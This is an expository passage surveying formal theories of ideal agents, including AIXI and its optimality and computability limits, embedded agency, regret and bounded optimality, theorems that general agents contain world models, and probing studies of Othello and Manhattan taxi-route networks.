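Before the fourth pull, the mixture assigns an 87% probability to a payout because the simplest theory still has the most weight. A single pull without a payout eliminates that theory. The longest program then has the most weight, although it started with the least.

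AIXI does the same with all computable environments at once. Its definition is Hutter's formula for a known environment, with $\xi$ in place of $\mu$. Since rewards are part of the percepts, AIXI also has to learn its goal from experience. If its environment is a series of chess games with a reward for each win, it has to learn both the rules and what counts as winning.

The definition assumes only that the environment is computable, or at least that a program can approximate its probabilities in a certain way. No known fact about physics rules this out, and it is a much weaker assumption than having the correct theory. It seems to answer step 4 of the argument, though that depends on how well AIXI would act.

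### What mathematicians have proved about AIXI

The strongest results concern prediction. At each step, compare the probabilities that $\xi$ and $\mu$ give to the next percept and square the difference. Over an unlimited number of steps, these squares have an expected total of less than

$$\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)+c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $\mu$. If the true environment has a program of 1,000 bits, for example, the total is less than about 693 plus the constant. The differences therefore have to shrink towards zero, and simpler worlds have a lower limit on the total error. In this sense, a predictor that starts without the correct theory comes to predict as well as one that has it.

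This result holds only for the history that actually occurs, not for predictions of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. AIXI needs those predictions to compare its options. Hutter noted this gap in 2000. He expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no other program could learn significantly faster, but he had not proved it. Legg and Hutter later cited a theorem that AIXI reaches optimal performance wherever a general agent can.

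Leike and Hutter (2015) undermine most of these claims in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, where they conclude that no optimality result for AIXI remains that is both non-trivial and objective. One earlier result was that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This result is trivial because every policy is Pareto optimal. If a rival to any given policy at some point chooses a different action, some computable environment gives the full reward forever after the given policy's choice and nothing after any other choice. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't do at least as well in all of them.

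AIXI also earns the highest average reward over all environments, weighted by its own prior. This follows from its definition, so it doesn't show that the weights are good. There are better guarantees for narrower classes of environments, such as those in which every mistake is reversible and the agent plans further ahead as it ages. But the theorem Legg and Hutter cited does not apply to the class of all computable environments.

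No computer can run AIXI. *On the Computability of AIXI* proves this by contradiction. Suppose some program computes AIXI's actions. We can then build an environment that runs this program, gives no reward as long as the agent does what the program does, and gives full reward forever once the agent does anything else. This environment is computable, so AIXI assigns it some positive weight $w$. While AIXI acts in this environment and matches the program, it receives no reward, and its expected future reward from continuing falls towards zero. But its observations never contradict this environment, so its expected reward from deviating stays at least $w$. Once the expected reward from continuing falls below $w$, AIXI should deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

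Leike and Hutter obtain a slightly weaker ideal that is easier to approach by changing how AIXI values futures that might end early. A program can then keep revising its choice until it settles on a nearly optimal action, though nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter think any definition of a perfect agent should meet at least this standard, because otherwise it can't guide practical work.

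Hutter also defined a computable variant, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. AIXItl itself takes about $t\cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle, so even with a limit of 100 bits, it takes about $10^{30}$ times as many steps as a single program is allowed. It also relies on formal proofs about the programs it considers. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a prior under which AIXItl never acts.

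### An intelligence measure built the same way

Legg and Hutter turned the same mixture into a definition of intelligence. They surveyed informal definitions by psychologists and others, and condensed them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of $\pi$ in $\mu$. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ makes success in simpler environments count for more. The formula does not refer to a single true environment, so this definition of intelligence does not require a theory of the world.

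IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it does well in one fairly complex environment and fails in almost all others. A simple program that records which actions have led to rewards scores higher, since it can exploit some regularity in a great many environments. Legg and Hutter don't know how humans would score. People are good at handling the kinds of information their senses provide, but they might not do especially well in arbitrary environments compared with some learning algorithms.

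AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, so it is an upper limit rather than a definition of human-level intelligence. No computable agent reaches that limit. The measure isn't computable either, because no program can find $K(\mu)$ in general. However, *From AGI to ASI* suggests that the scores of approximations can rise continuously with more data and computing power, given the right algorithms.

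Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, questions whether simple environments should count for more. When an agent looks for explanations, shorter ones are better, but in an intelligence test the environments are the questions, and longer programs can be harder questions. Legg and Hutter answer that complexity is not the same as difficulty, since an environment that always gives the full reward is easy however complicated its other behaviour is.

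A measure can reward learning only if it gives more weight to some environments than to others. Hibbard considers environments with a fixed number of states that never return to an earlier state, and weights them equally. Every agent then gets the same score, because in this collection the past contains no information about the future.

### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so AIXI and the intelligence measure depend on that choice too. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) still defines the prior relative to a fixed universal machine. The choice of machine matters little for prediction in the long run, because a program for one machine also works on another with an interpreter in front of it. Switching machines therefore adds at most a constant number of bits to a program's length, and at most a constant number of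 wrong predictions about a deterministic sequence.

An agent's measured intelligence can depend almost entirely on the choice of machine. Hibbard takes an arbitrary environment and builds a machine on which the one-bit program "1" computes it. Every other useful program must start with eleven zeros. The chosen environment therefore has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have less than 1/1,000. An agent's score is then half its reward in the chosen environment, plus less than 0.001. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue outscores any general learner that plays noticeably worse.

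A badly chosen machine can also ruin AIXI's behaviour. Leike and Hutter's clearest case is the *dogmatic prior*, which can be built for any computable policy, however foolish. It gives a weight of 1/2 to a "hell" environment and a weight of $\varepsilon/2$ to the ordinary mixture. The hell environment behaves just like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it.

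If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, AIXI is about 99% confident that disobedience leads to hell. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so it expects less than 0.01 from disobeying. It therefore follows the policy as long as the expected reward for doing so under the ordinary mixture is more than 0.01. Experience can't correct this belief, because both environments give an obedient agent the same percepts. In a task with a reward for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, while random guessing would get half.

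One might require that programs translate easily between the reference machine and some ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculate what this would exclude. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. In the other direction, the extra length depends mostly on how complicated the dogmatic policy is, so a simple policy adds little. The requirement also needs someone to choose which machine counts as ordinary. An attempt to find a natural machine mathematically, based on how easily universal machines simulate one another, failed because the calculation has no solution.

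Hibbard proposes describing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, and setting a minimum and maximum program length. He acknowledges that this skews the collection towards environments that resemble the physical world. The choice is sensible, but it means the designer puts some knowledge of the world into the prior. That knowledge is far less than a correct theory, and it is hard to specify exactly because nobody has a formal criterion that separates reasonable priors from dogmatic ones.

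Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, blames the separation between the agent and its world. In AIXI, a reference machine stands between the agent's programs and reality, so one can measure success on one machine while the agent reasons on another. Bennett wants to remove this layer by treating the agent as part of reality. His agent models tasks instead of whole environments, and prefers the *weakest* model that fits its examples, which is roughly the one that applies to the widest range of tasks. Bennett reports experiments in which this rule generalised better than choosing the shortest description.

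His approach replaces the choice of language with a physical fact, namely which statements the agent's hardware can express. That makes the prior less arbitrary, but anyone applying the definition must still describe the hardware and its relation to the rest of the world in those terms.

### An agent inside the world it models

AIXI affects its environment only through its actions and learns about it only through its percepts. *Embedded Agency* compares this with a person playing a video game, who can hold every possible game in mind and never appears in any of them. A robot's processor, by contrast, is part of the world, takes up space, gives off heat and can break.

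Soares describes a game in which this matters. A box contains ten prizes. The agent can take one of them, or do an enormous calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. A thermometer in the box detects heat from the agent's processor and destroys the prizes if the agent computes too much. The reward depends on how the agent computes its action as well as on the action itself. An environment in Hutter's sense receives only the actions, so it can't represent this game.

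An agent inside its world is also too small to store a complete theory of it, so its hypotheses can't include the true environment, and it loses the guarantee that its predictions converge. Idealised agents without size limits have a related problem. AIXI, for example, considers only computable environments but isn't computable itself, so none of the environments it considers can contain another AIXI.

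*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) addresses this second difficulty. Its agents have hypotheses about whole universes that include themselves, and they predict their own actions as well as their percepts. The construction uses *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that can answer questions about machines that consult the same device. With these, the true universe can be among an agent's hypotheses even if it contains several such agents predicting one another.

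AIXI is progress on the theory of ideal agents, but it doesn't help a physical machine with limited memory. People manage with simplified models, but no known theory of how to choose them has guarantees like Solomonoff's.

### Actions that the agent does not take

To choose between two actions, an agent has to know what would happen under each, but it observes the result of only the one it takes. AIXI therefore learns to predict the results of its own behaviour and may stay wrong about everything else, as the dogmatic prior shows. It could make correct predictions for its entire life and never learn that a better option was available.

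For an agent that is part of its world, even the meaning of "would happen" is unclear. Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. If it knows itself well enough to be certain it will take the $5, it gives taking the $10 a probability of zero. The usual formula for the expected result of taking the $10 divides by that probability, so it is undefined.

Reasoning by logical proof can be worse. *Embedded Agency* describes a program that searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$". If it finds one with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the $5, and otherwise the $10. Given enough time, the program always takes the $5.

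The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. If one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, one can prove the statement. Let $P$ be the statement "if the program takes the \$5, it gets 5, and if it takes the \$10, it gets 0". Suppose that $P$ is provable. The program then finds the proof, takes the \$5 and gets 5, so the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the \$10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if $P$ is provable, it is true. The program can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove $P$, and it takes the \$5.

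If a theory is correct when everything it implies is true, a correct theory of this small world can imply that taking the $10 yields nothing. The program then acts on a true statement and still makes the wrong choice. To be useful for decisions, a theory must also be right about actions the agent won't take, and there is no agreed definition of what that means when the agent is part of the world.

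One answer, which Meulemans and colleagues adopt, is for an agent to treat its own action as evidence. Suppose two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. An agent that treats its choice as evidence expects its copy to choose the same, so it cooperates. The orthodox answer is to betray, because neither agent's choice causes the other's. Supporters of the two answers can agree on every fact about the agents and still disagree about what the agents should do.

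### Learning and deciding as one problem

AIXI has two separable parts. The mixture $\xi$ learns about the world, and the alternating maxima and averages choose an action. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of AI alignment, objects to separating learning a model from deciding by it. Kosoy's research agenda from 2018 treats them as one problem and judges an agent by its *regret*,

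$$\max_\pi V_\mu^\pi - V_\mu^{\text{agent}},$$

which is how much less reward it earns than the best policy for the true environment $\mu$.

The dogmatic agent accurately predicts what it will see, but its regret can still be very large because it never tries the actions that would show it a better way to act. Judging an agent on its predictions alone doesn't reward exploration, which low regret often requires. Limited memory is a further reason to consider prediction and regret together, since an agent that can't model everything should keep the details that matter for its decisions. The connection may also run in the other direction, since one can sometimes recover a model from an agent's behaviour.

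The definition of regret refers to the true environment, but the agent doesn't need to know what that environment is. A designer tries to prove that regret stays low in every environment in some class. This weakens step 4 of the argument, because a specification based on regret refers to the correct theory without requiring anyone to have it.

The class can't include every environment. Two environments could each have a red and a blue button. In one, pressing red first gives the full reward forever and pressing blue first gives nothing forever. In the other, the colours are reversed. An agent can't tell them apart before the first press, so any agent has high regret in at least one. Legg and Hutter give another example, in which a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" An intelligent player would say yes, and each "yes" earns the player the note until the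 thirteenth, when the man shoots the player.

More exploration doesn't remove such traps. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, a version of AIXI with deliberate exploration. In any computable environment, its average shortfall from the best it could still achieve tends to zero, whatever the reference machine. But the best it could still achieve depends on where it has ended up, so an agent can meet this standard by falling into a trap where no action makes any difference. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. A useful guarantee therefore needs an assumption about which mistakes the agent can undo, or a source of advice that warns it about those it can't.

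### Bounded optimality

AIXI specifies the best action and ignores what it costs to find. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had already proposed to specify the best program for a particular computer instead. Let $M$ be the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ the set of programs it can run, and $\mathbf{E}$ a class of environments with probabilities attached. A program is *bounded optimal* if it is

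$$\ell^*=\arg\max_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(\ell,M,\mathbf{E}),$$

where $V$ is the average value of what happens when $M$ runs $\ell$ in those environments. The world doesn't wait while the program is thinking, so a slow program pays for its slowness.

One of their examples is a machine that sorts mail. Suppose a letter arrives every second, and the designer can choose among three methods of reading addresses. One takes 0.2 seconds and is right 90% of the time, another takes 0.8 seconds and is right 97% of the time, and a third takes 3 seconds and is right 99.5% of the time. The best program uses the 0.8-second method, because the most accurate one can't finish before the next letter arrives. On a computer half as fast, the best program uses the quickest method, and on one four times as fast, it uses the most accurate.

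This definition avoids several of AIXI's problems. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so one of them must be the best, and by definition the machine can run it. That program doesn't need room for a complete theory of the world. With a suitable description of the environments, $V$ could even account for the heat that the processor gives off in Soares's game.

Finding the program is hard, because there are $2^{1000}$ programs of 1,000 bits, and comparing them requires knowing how each would do in $\mathbf{E}$. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a more lenient standard, *asymptotic* bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as the best program does on the original machine, however complex the environments become. This makes it possible to build good programs out of good parts without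 getting every detail right.

Someone still has to supply $\mathbf{E}$. For a mail sorter, this means knowing how often letters arrive and what the addresses look like, which people can measure. For an agent that acts in the world at large, it means describing the situations the agent might meet and how they respond to its actions. A specification that only forbids harm also needs such a description. The best program might contain no explicit theory of the world, but proving that it is the best requires a theory of $\mathbf{E}$.

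## A proof that general agents contain a model of their world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, someone who sees only its choices can work out approximately how its world responds to every action. They present this theorem against a 1991 proposal by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He held that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can arise in agents that sense and act without learning an explicit representation of their surroundings.

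A famous 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby appears similar to this result, as it holds that a regulator can control something well only by being a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. A regulator that takes the same action in every state would meet this condition, but nobody could predict anything from such a "model".

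### Worlds, goals and failure rates

The new theorem applies to a *controlled Markov process*, a world with a finite number of states and actions. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent always sees the current state, the probabilities never change, and some series of actions can lead from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any set of estimates of these probabilities whose error stays within a known limit.

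The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, whether now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is its *depth*, $n$. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine by following a set series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The robot should choose whichever option is more likely to succeed.

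An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$,

$$\Pr(\text{the agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi}\Pr(\text{policy } \pi \text{ succeeds}).$$

If the best possible policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must achieve it at least 72% of the time. Because no policy can predict a fair coin, failing to predict it doesn't put the agent behind the best policy. But the agent may do much worse than that policy if it doesn't know that the coin is fair.

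### How a first action reveals a probability

Suppose a robot arm hovers over a cup, and each attempt to grip it succeeds with probability $P$. The robot can meet its goal in two ways. It can press a green button and then make ten attempts of which at most $k$ succeed, or press a red button and then make ten of which more than $k$ succeed. It can't influence how many attempts succeed, so only its choice of button matters. If $P$ is 0.3, the chances are as follows.

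| $k$ | Green: at most $k$ successes | Red: more than $k$ successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% |
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

The best policy presses red up to $k = 2$ and green from $k = 3$. Someone who asks about each $k$ in turn and sees the switch at 3 can estimate $P$ as 3/10. The questioner needs only the first action the robot's policy selects, so the robot never has to grip anything.

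An imperfect robot may switch slightly too early or too late. With $\delta = 0.1$, it can choose the worse button only if that button's chance is at least 90% of the better one's. The chances aren't that close in any row of the table, so the robot still switches at 3. With $\delta = 0.4$, it could switch at 2, because 38% is more than 60% of 62%, and the estimate would then be 0.2.

The questioner repeats this for every combination of state, action and next state to obtain the whole world model. More attempts give finer estimates. Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for reaching the state and taking the action and one for the outcome. The button press adds one sub-goal to the whole goal, so a goal with ten attempts has depth 21.

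### The error bound

For an agent with failure rate $\delta$ on goals up to depth $n$, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof uses a standard inequality that limits how far the switching point can be from the average number of successes. With $n = 101$, $\delta = 0.1$ and a true probability of $P = 0.5$, the bound is $\sqrt{0.5/90}$, or about 0.075, so the estimate must be between 42.5% and 57.5%.

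For $P = 0.01$, the bound is about 0.015, which is more than $P$, so the estimate can be zero. The problem comes from the goals as well as the proof. A goal of depth 101 allows 50 attempts, and an event with a 1% chance fails to happen in all 50 about 61% of the time. An agent that knows the true odds therefore bets on "never", and so does an agent that thinks the event is impossible. The two agents make the same choices for every $k$, so even a perfect score on these goals doesn't require knowing that the event can occur. This gap is serious if the event is a crash. Under the formula, guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of $P$ requires goals with about 22,000 sub-goals.

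Greater goal depth can make up for lower reliability. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$ may do only a tenth as well as the best policy, but if it maintains that level on goals of depth 901, the bound is the same as for an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ at depth 101. The theorem assumes competence at all goals up to depth $n$, but the proof requires less than this, because it uses only about $n$ of those goals for each probability.

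### Agents with immediate or single goals

A second theorem in the same paper covers goals that the agent must achieve at the very next step. It shows that even a perfect policy for all such goals puts no limit on any transition probability, because the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If pulling the left lever is the best way to turn on a light, the agent should pull it whether it works 90% of the time or 2%. In the extreme case, all actions have the same effects, so every policy is perfect and the agent's choices are compatible with any probabilities.

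An agent that plans far ahead but pursues a single goal reveals a little more. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that someone who starts with no knowledge of an environment with $N$ states and $M$ actions gains exactly $N\log_2 M$ bits of information about it by learning the best policy for one reward function. This is the information needed to name one action for each state. For 20 states and 5 actions, it is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment has 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent's behaviour can therefore contain a full model only if the agent is general as well as far-sighted.

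### Experiments

Richens and colleagues tested their approach in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. The researchers then used a simplified version of the questioning method to estimate the transition probabilities from each agent's choices. The table gives the average error over ten agents.

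| Maximum goal depth setting | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduce the error until the questions require more precision than the agent's own knowledge has. After that, only more experience reduces it. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them, but the method still worked as long as they did well on average.

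These agents had a world model by design. They estimated the probabilities from experience and used those estimates to plan. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an existing model, but not that an agent built without one will acquire one.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, tested agents of that second kind. A "model-free" agent learns a value for each action, the total future reward it expects after taking that action, without trying to predict the next state. In a maze with one prize, the value of a move shows how far the next square is from the prize, but not which of several equally distant squares it is. Values for a second prize elsewhere can distinguish those squares. With enough goals, only one model of the world fits all the values, and Letcher and colleagues search for it by adjusting a candidate model until it matches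 those values.

In a small grid world with four rooms, one goal was enough to recover the model almost perfectly when the outcome of each move was certain. A windy version took four goals, and one with random teleporting took 20. In another experiment, agents learned to control a simulated arm using four goals that concerned only its position. A policy trained entirely inside an extracted model could reach target speeds almost as well as possible. Across agents, performance and model accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.98. These results are much better evidence than the first experiment that agents learn models without being built to, though the method requires access to the agent's internal values as well as its choices.

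### Randomised agents and hidden states

The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, provided $\delta$ is below 1/2. At 1/2 the argument fails, because an agent that chooses between the two buttons by coin toss succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. The bound is also looser. For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of depth 101, it is about 0.12 instead of 0.075.

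Cifuentes's proof also works with much simpler goals. The goal "at most $k$ successes in 50 attempts" is a long list of alternatives, one for each order in which the successes and failures could come. Cifuentes's goals have only two alternatives, such as one success in a single attempt or eight failures in a row. If $P$ is 0.2, the best policy prefers one success (20%) to eight failures (17%), but seven failures (21%) to one success. These two choices alone show that $P$ is between about 0.19 and 0.20. For agents that don't choose at random, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log n/n$, faster than in the original bound.

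His third extension covers worlds where the agent can't see the true state. This one is stranger, because it holds even if all states look the same to the agent. The goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has. After its first action it can move at random, since it will eventually make the required attempts by accident. It only needs to know which alternative is more likely. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if speed mattered, and that it does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes.

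*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies goals of that more natural kind and requires the agent to do well only on average. When the agent sees everything, its choices again reveal approximate transition probabilities. When it doesn't, two worlds with different hidden workings can produce the same observable behaviour, so good performance need not reveal which one the agent is in. The agent must still remember whatever distinguishes situations with different futures, as far as its tasks test the difference. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) addresses a similar question for agents that aren't told which task they face.

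### Knowledge in pieces

The theorem assumes that one failure rate $\delta$ holds for every goal up to depth $n$. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is unrealistic, because if a suboptimal agent looks only at the current state and doesn't choose at random, then for any $\delta$ below 1 there is a deep enough goal at which it does worse than $\delta$ allows. This can happen when small shortfalls multiply. An agent that does 99% as well as the best policy on each sub-goal does 37% as well over 100 independent sub-goals, and less than 1% as well over 500.

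This is consistent with the original theorem, which fixes the maximum depth in advance, but it suggests that real agents model some parts of their world well and others badly. Lu and colleagues therefore examine each transition separately and get a tighter bound for those the agent has mastered. In one of their tests, with $n = 100$, their bound on the error was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original bound.

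A maze with 625 states had a key and a door at transitions that had passed this test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often went in circles on its way to the pen and paper.

However, the examiner needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether a transition passes. The method can therefore audit an agent's knowledge of an environment people already understand, but it can't reveal how an unfamiliar one works. Lu and colleagues also prove that where an agent performs badly, one can always construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent, so the agent's choices alone can't rule that model out.

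Many agents may need only partial knowledge of their world. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove that agents that carry out instructions in ordinary language must have predictive models of the states and actions relevant to those instructions. In their robotics tests, planning with these partial models earned higher rewards than planning with full ones.

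### What is left of Brooks's view

An agent that relies on the world as its own model looks again whenever it needs to know something. This works for facts about the present but not for the goals in the proof, because the agent has to choose a button before the first attempt, and its choice amounts to a forecast of the next 50 attempts. The second theorem shows that if every goal concerns only the next step, an agent can act perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities, as Brooks would have expected.

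Most real tasks are somewhere in between. A person who isn't sure how well a grip works can try it a few times before committing to a plan. The either-or goals don't allow this, because the agent's first action commits it to a plan. An agent that learns quickly on the job might therefore be very capable in practice and still do badly on these goals. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will have to learn partly on the job where nobody can obtain a good model in advance.

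They also claim only that the agent's policy contains a model, which the agent may never use to plan. A huge table listing the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, although nothing in it would look like a map. Brooks could accept that the information is there and still deny that the agent *represents* the world. But he would have to give up the hope that an agent could become general without acquiring the information that a model would contain.

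### Which way the reduction runs

The theorem reduces modelling an environment to acting well in it, so acting well is at least as hard as modelling. Richens and colleagues also conclude that training a general agent for the real world is "at least as hard (and possibly much harder)" as learning an accurate model of it.

The claim that a correct theory of the world is at least AI-complete needs a reduction in the opposite direction, from acting to modelling. Planning provides this reduction by turning a correct model into an agent that acts well, although it can require an enormous amount of computation, as with Hutter's formula. This is step 1 of the argument. The new theorem adds no support for it, so citing the theorem as proof that world modelling is AI-complete reverses the reduction.

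The theorem also doesn't support step 2, that finding the theory takes general intelligence. It shows that a general agent has a model, but it doesn't rule out that something much simpler could find the same model. In the first experiment, the agents found it simply by moving at random and counting what happened. With 20 states and 5 actions, 10,000 steps give an average of 100 tries for each combination of state and action, and a few lines of code can turn the counts into estimates.

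Counting stops working when there are too many states. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about $10^{30}$ states, and an agent will never visit most of them. To predict what happens in those states, it has to generalise from the few it has seen, and this may well take intelligence. The theorem shows that a sufficiently competent agent has generalised, but not how.

The theorem does have a consequence for the words "at least". If nobody can learn an accurate model of a domain, no agent can be general there in the theorem's sense, so Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents are limited to "solvable" domains. People don't know the odds of everything that could happen in the real world, so they don't meet the theorem's definition of a general agent, except for fairly shallow goals or in familiar surroundings. A machine with human-level intelligence wouldn't have to meet it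 either, so the model extracted from such a machine might be far from a correct theory of the world.

### Whether such a model is a correct theory

The theorem's assumptions exclude much of what people would want a theory of the world to cover. Every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out death and permanent damage. The questioning method depends on this because the agent has to return to the same state for each new attempt. An agent can't make 50 attempts at an action that destroys it, so the method gives no information about such traps, which also defeat guarantees for idealised learners. The probabilities must also stay fixed, which excludes cases such as a trading strategy that stops working once others copy it.

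Nayebi proves that questions about what would have happened can remain open even when an agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities exactly. Suppose two medicines each cure half of all patients. These probabilities don't show whether both medicines cure the same people, so we can't tell from them whether a patient who died after taking one would have survived on the other.

The probabilities can also fail to determine which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. An agent may know that a barometer and the air pressure fall together, without knowing whether moving the needle would change the pressure. This gap matters only when the agent's world changes, such as when someone tampers with the barometer. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt shows that agents able to adapt to a wide range of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model.

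The extracted model also describes a single environment. According to Zhu, "world" in "world model" refers to a broader ambition to learn things that are useful across many environments and tasks. A physicist's theory has this breadth because a few laws cover cases nobody has seen. The extracted model contains no such laws, only a probability for each combination of state, action and outcome.

Such a list could fairly be called an approximately correct theory of a small, closed world, since one can derive from it how likely any course of events is. But anyone applying the method must first specify the states. In the experiments, this meant numbering them from 1 to 20, while for the everyday world it would mean doing Cycorp's work of deciding what kinds of things there are.

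## What trained neural networks have learned about their worlds

A neural network can learn to predict the next item in a sequence without being given any information about what produces it. The theorem that general agents contain a model of their world doesn't establish what such a network has learned, because the theorem assumes much broader competence than predicting one kind of sequence. Researchers have therefore trained networks on small worlds whose rules they know exactly, and compared what the networks learned with the truth. Some researchers found a faithful model and others found hardly any model, partly because they measured different things.

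### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Telling which moves are legal requires knowing the discs' current colours, which a list of past moves doesn't include.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million such lists, taken from games of random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was then illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It can't simply have memorised games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data.

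To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers used a *probe*, a second, much smaller network trained to predict the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. At the best layer, the probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26% on an untrained network.

A probe can also pick up information the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the internal activity until the probe's output showed a single square changed, and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. Compared with the legal moves on the new board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the alteration and 0.12 with it. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, so the network evidently computes its moves from something like a board.

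A probe's result depends on how the researcher describes the world. A simpler kind of probe, which can only take weighted sums of the network's activity, was wrong about at least 20% of squares when it had to report whether discs were black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that this kind of probe works on the same network if it reports whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is.

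### Taxi routes and an incoherent street map

Checking whether the next move is legal is a weak test of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example, in which two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A move is legal if the column has room. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the grid, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

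They also prove that in a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, a network that correctly identifies the legal next steps after *every* possible history has recovered the rules completely. As the example shows, being right after nearly every history doesn't guarantee that the network has recovered much of the rules.

Their own tests examine longer continuations. *Compression* requires that two histories leading to the same state allow the same continuations. *Distinction* requires that histories leading to different states allow different continuations, even if the difference only appears many steps later.

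They tried these tests on routes through Manhattan, using the start and end points of real taxi rides and a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering.

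All three networks did extremely well by the usual standards. Nearly every next turn they predicted was legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. The networks did worse on the new tests and on detours, in which the researchers sometimes replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a route to the destination.

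| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of a detour per turn | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with varied street lengths | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the street map implied by the third network's routes. It contained streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They also added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just isolated mistakes.

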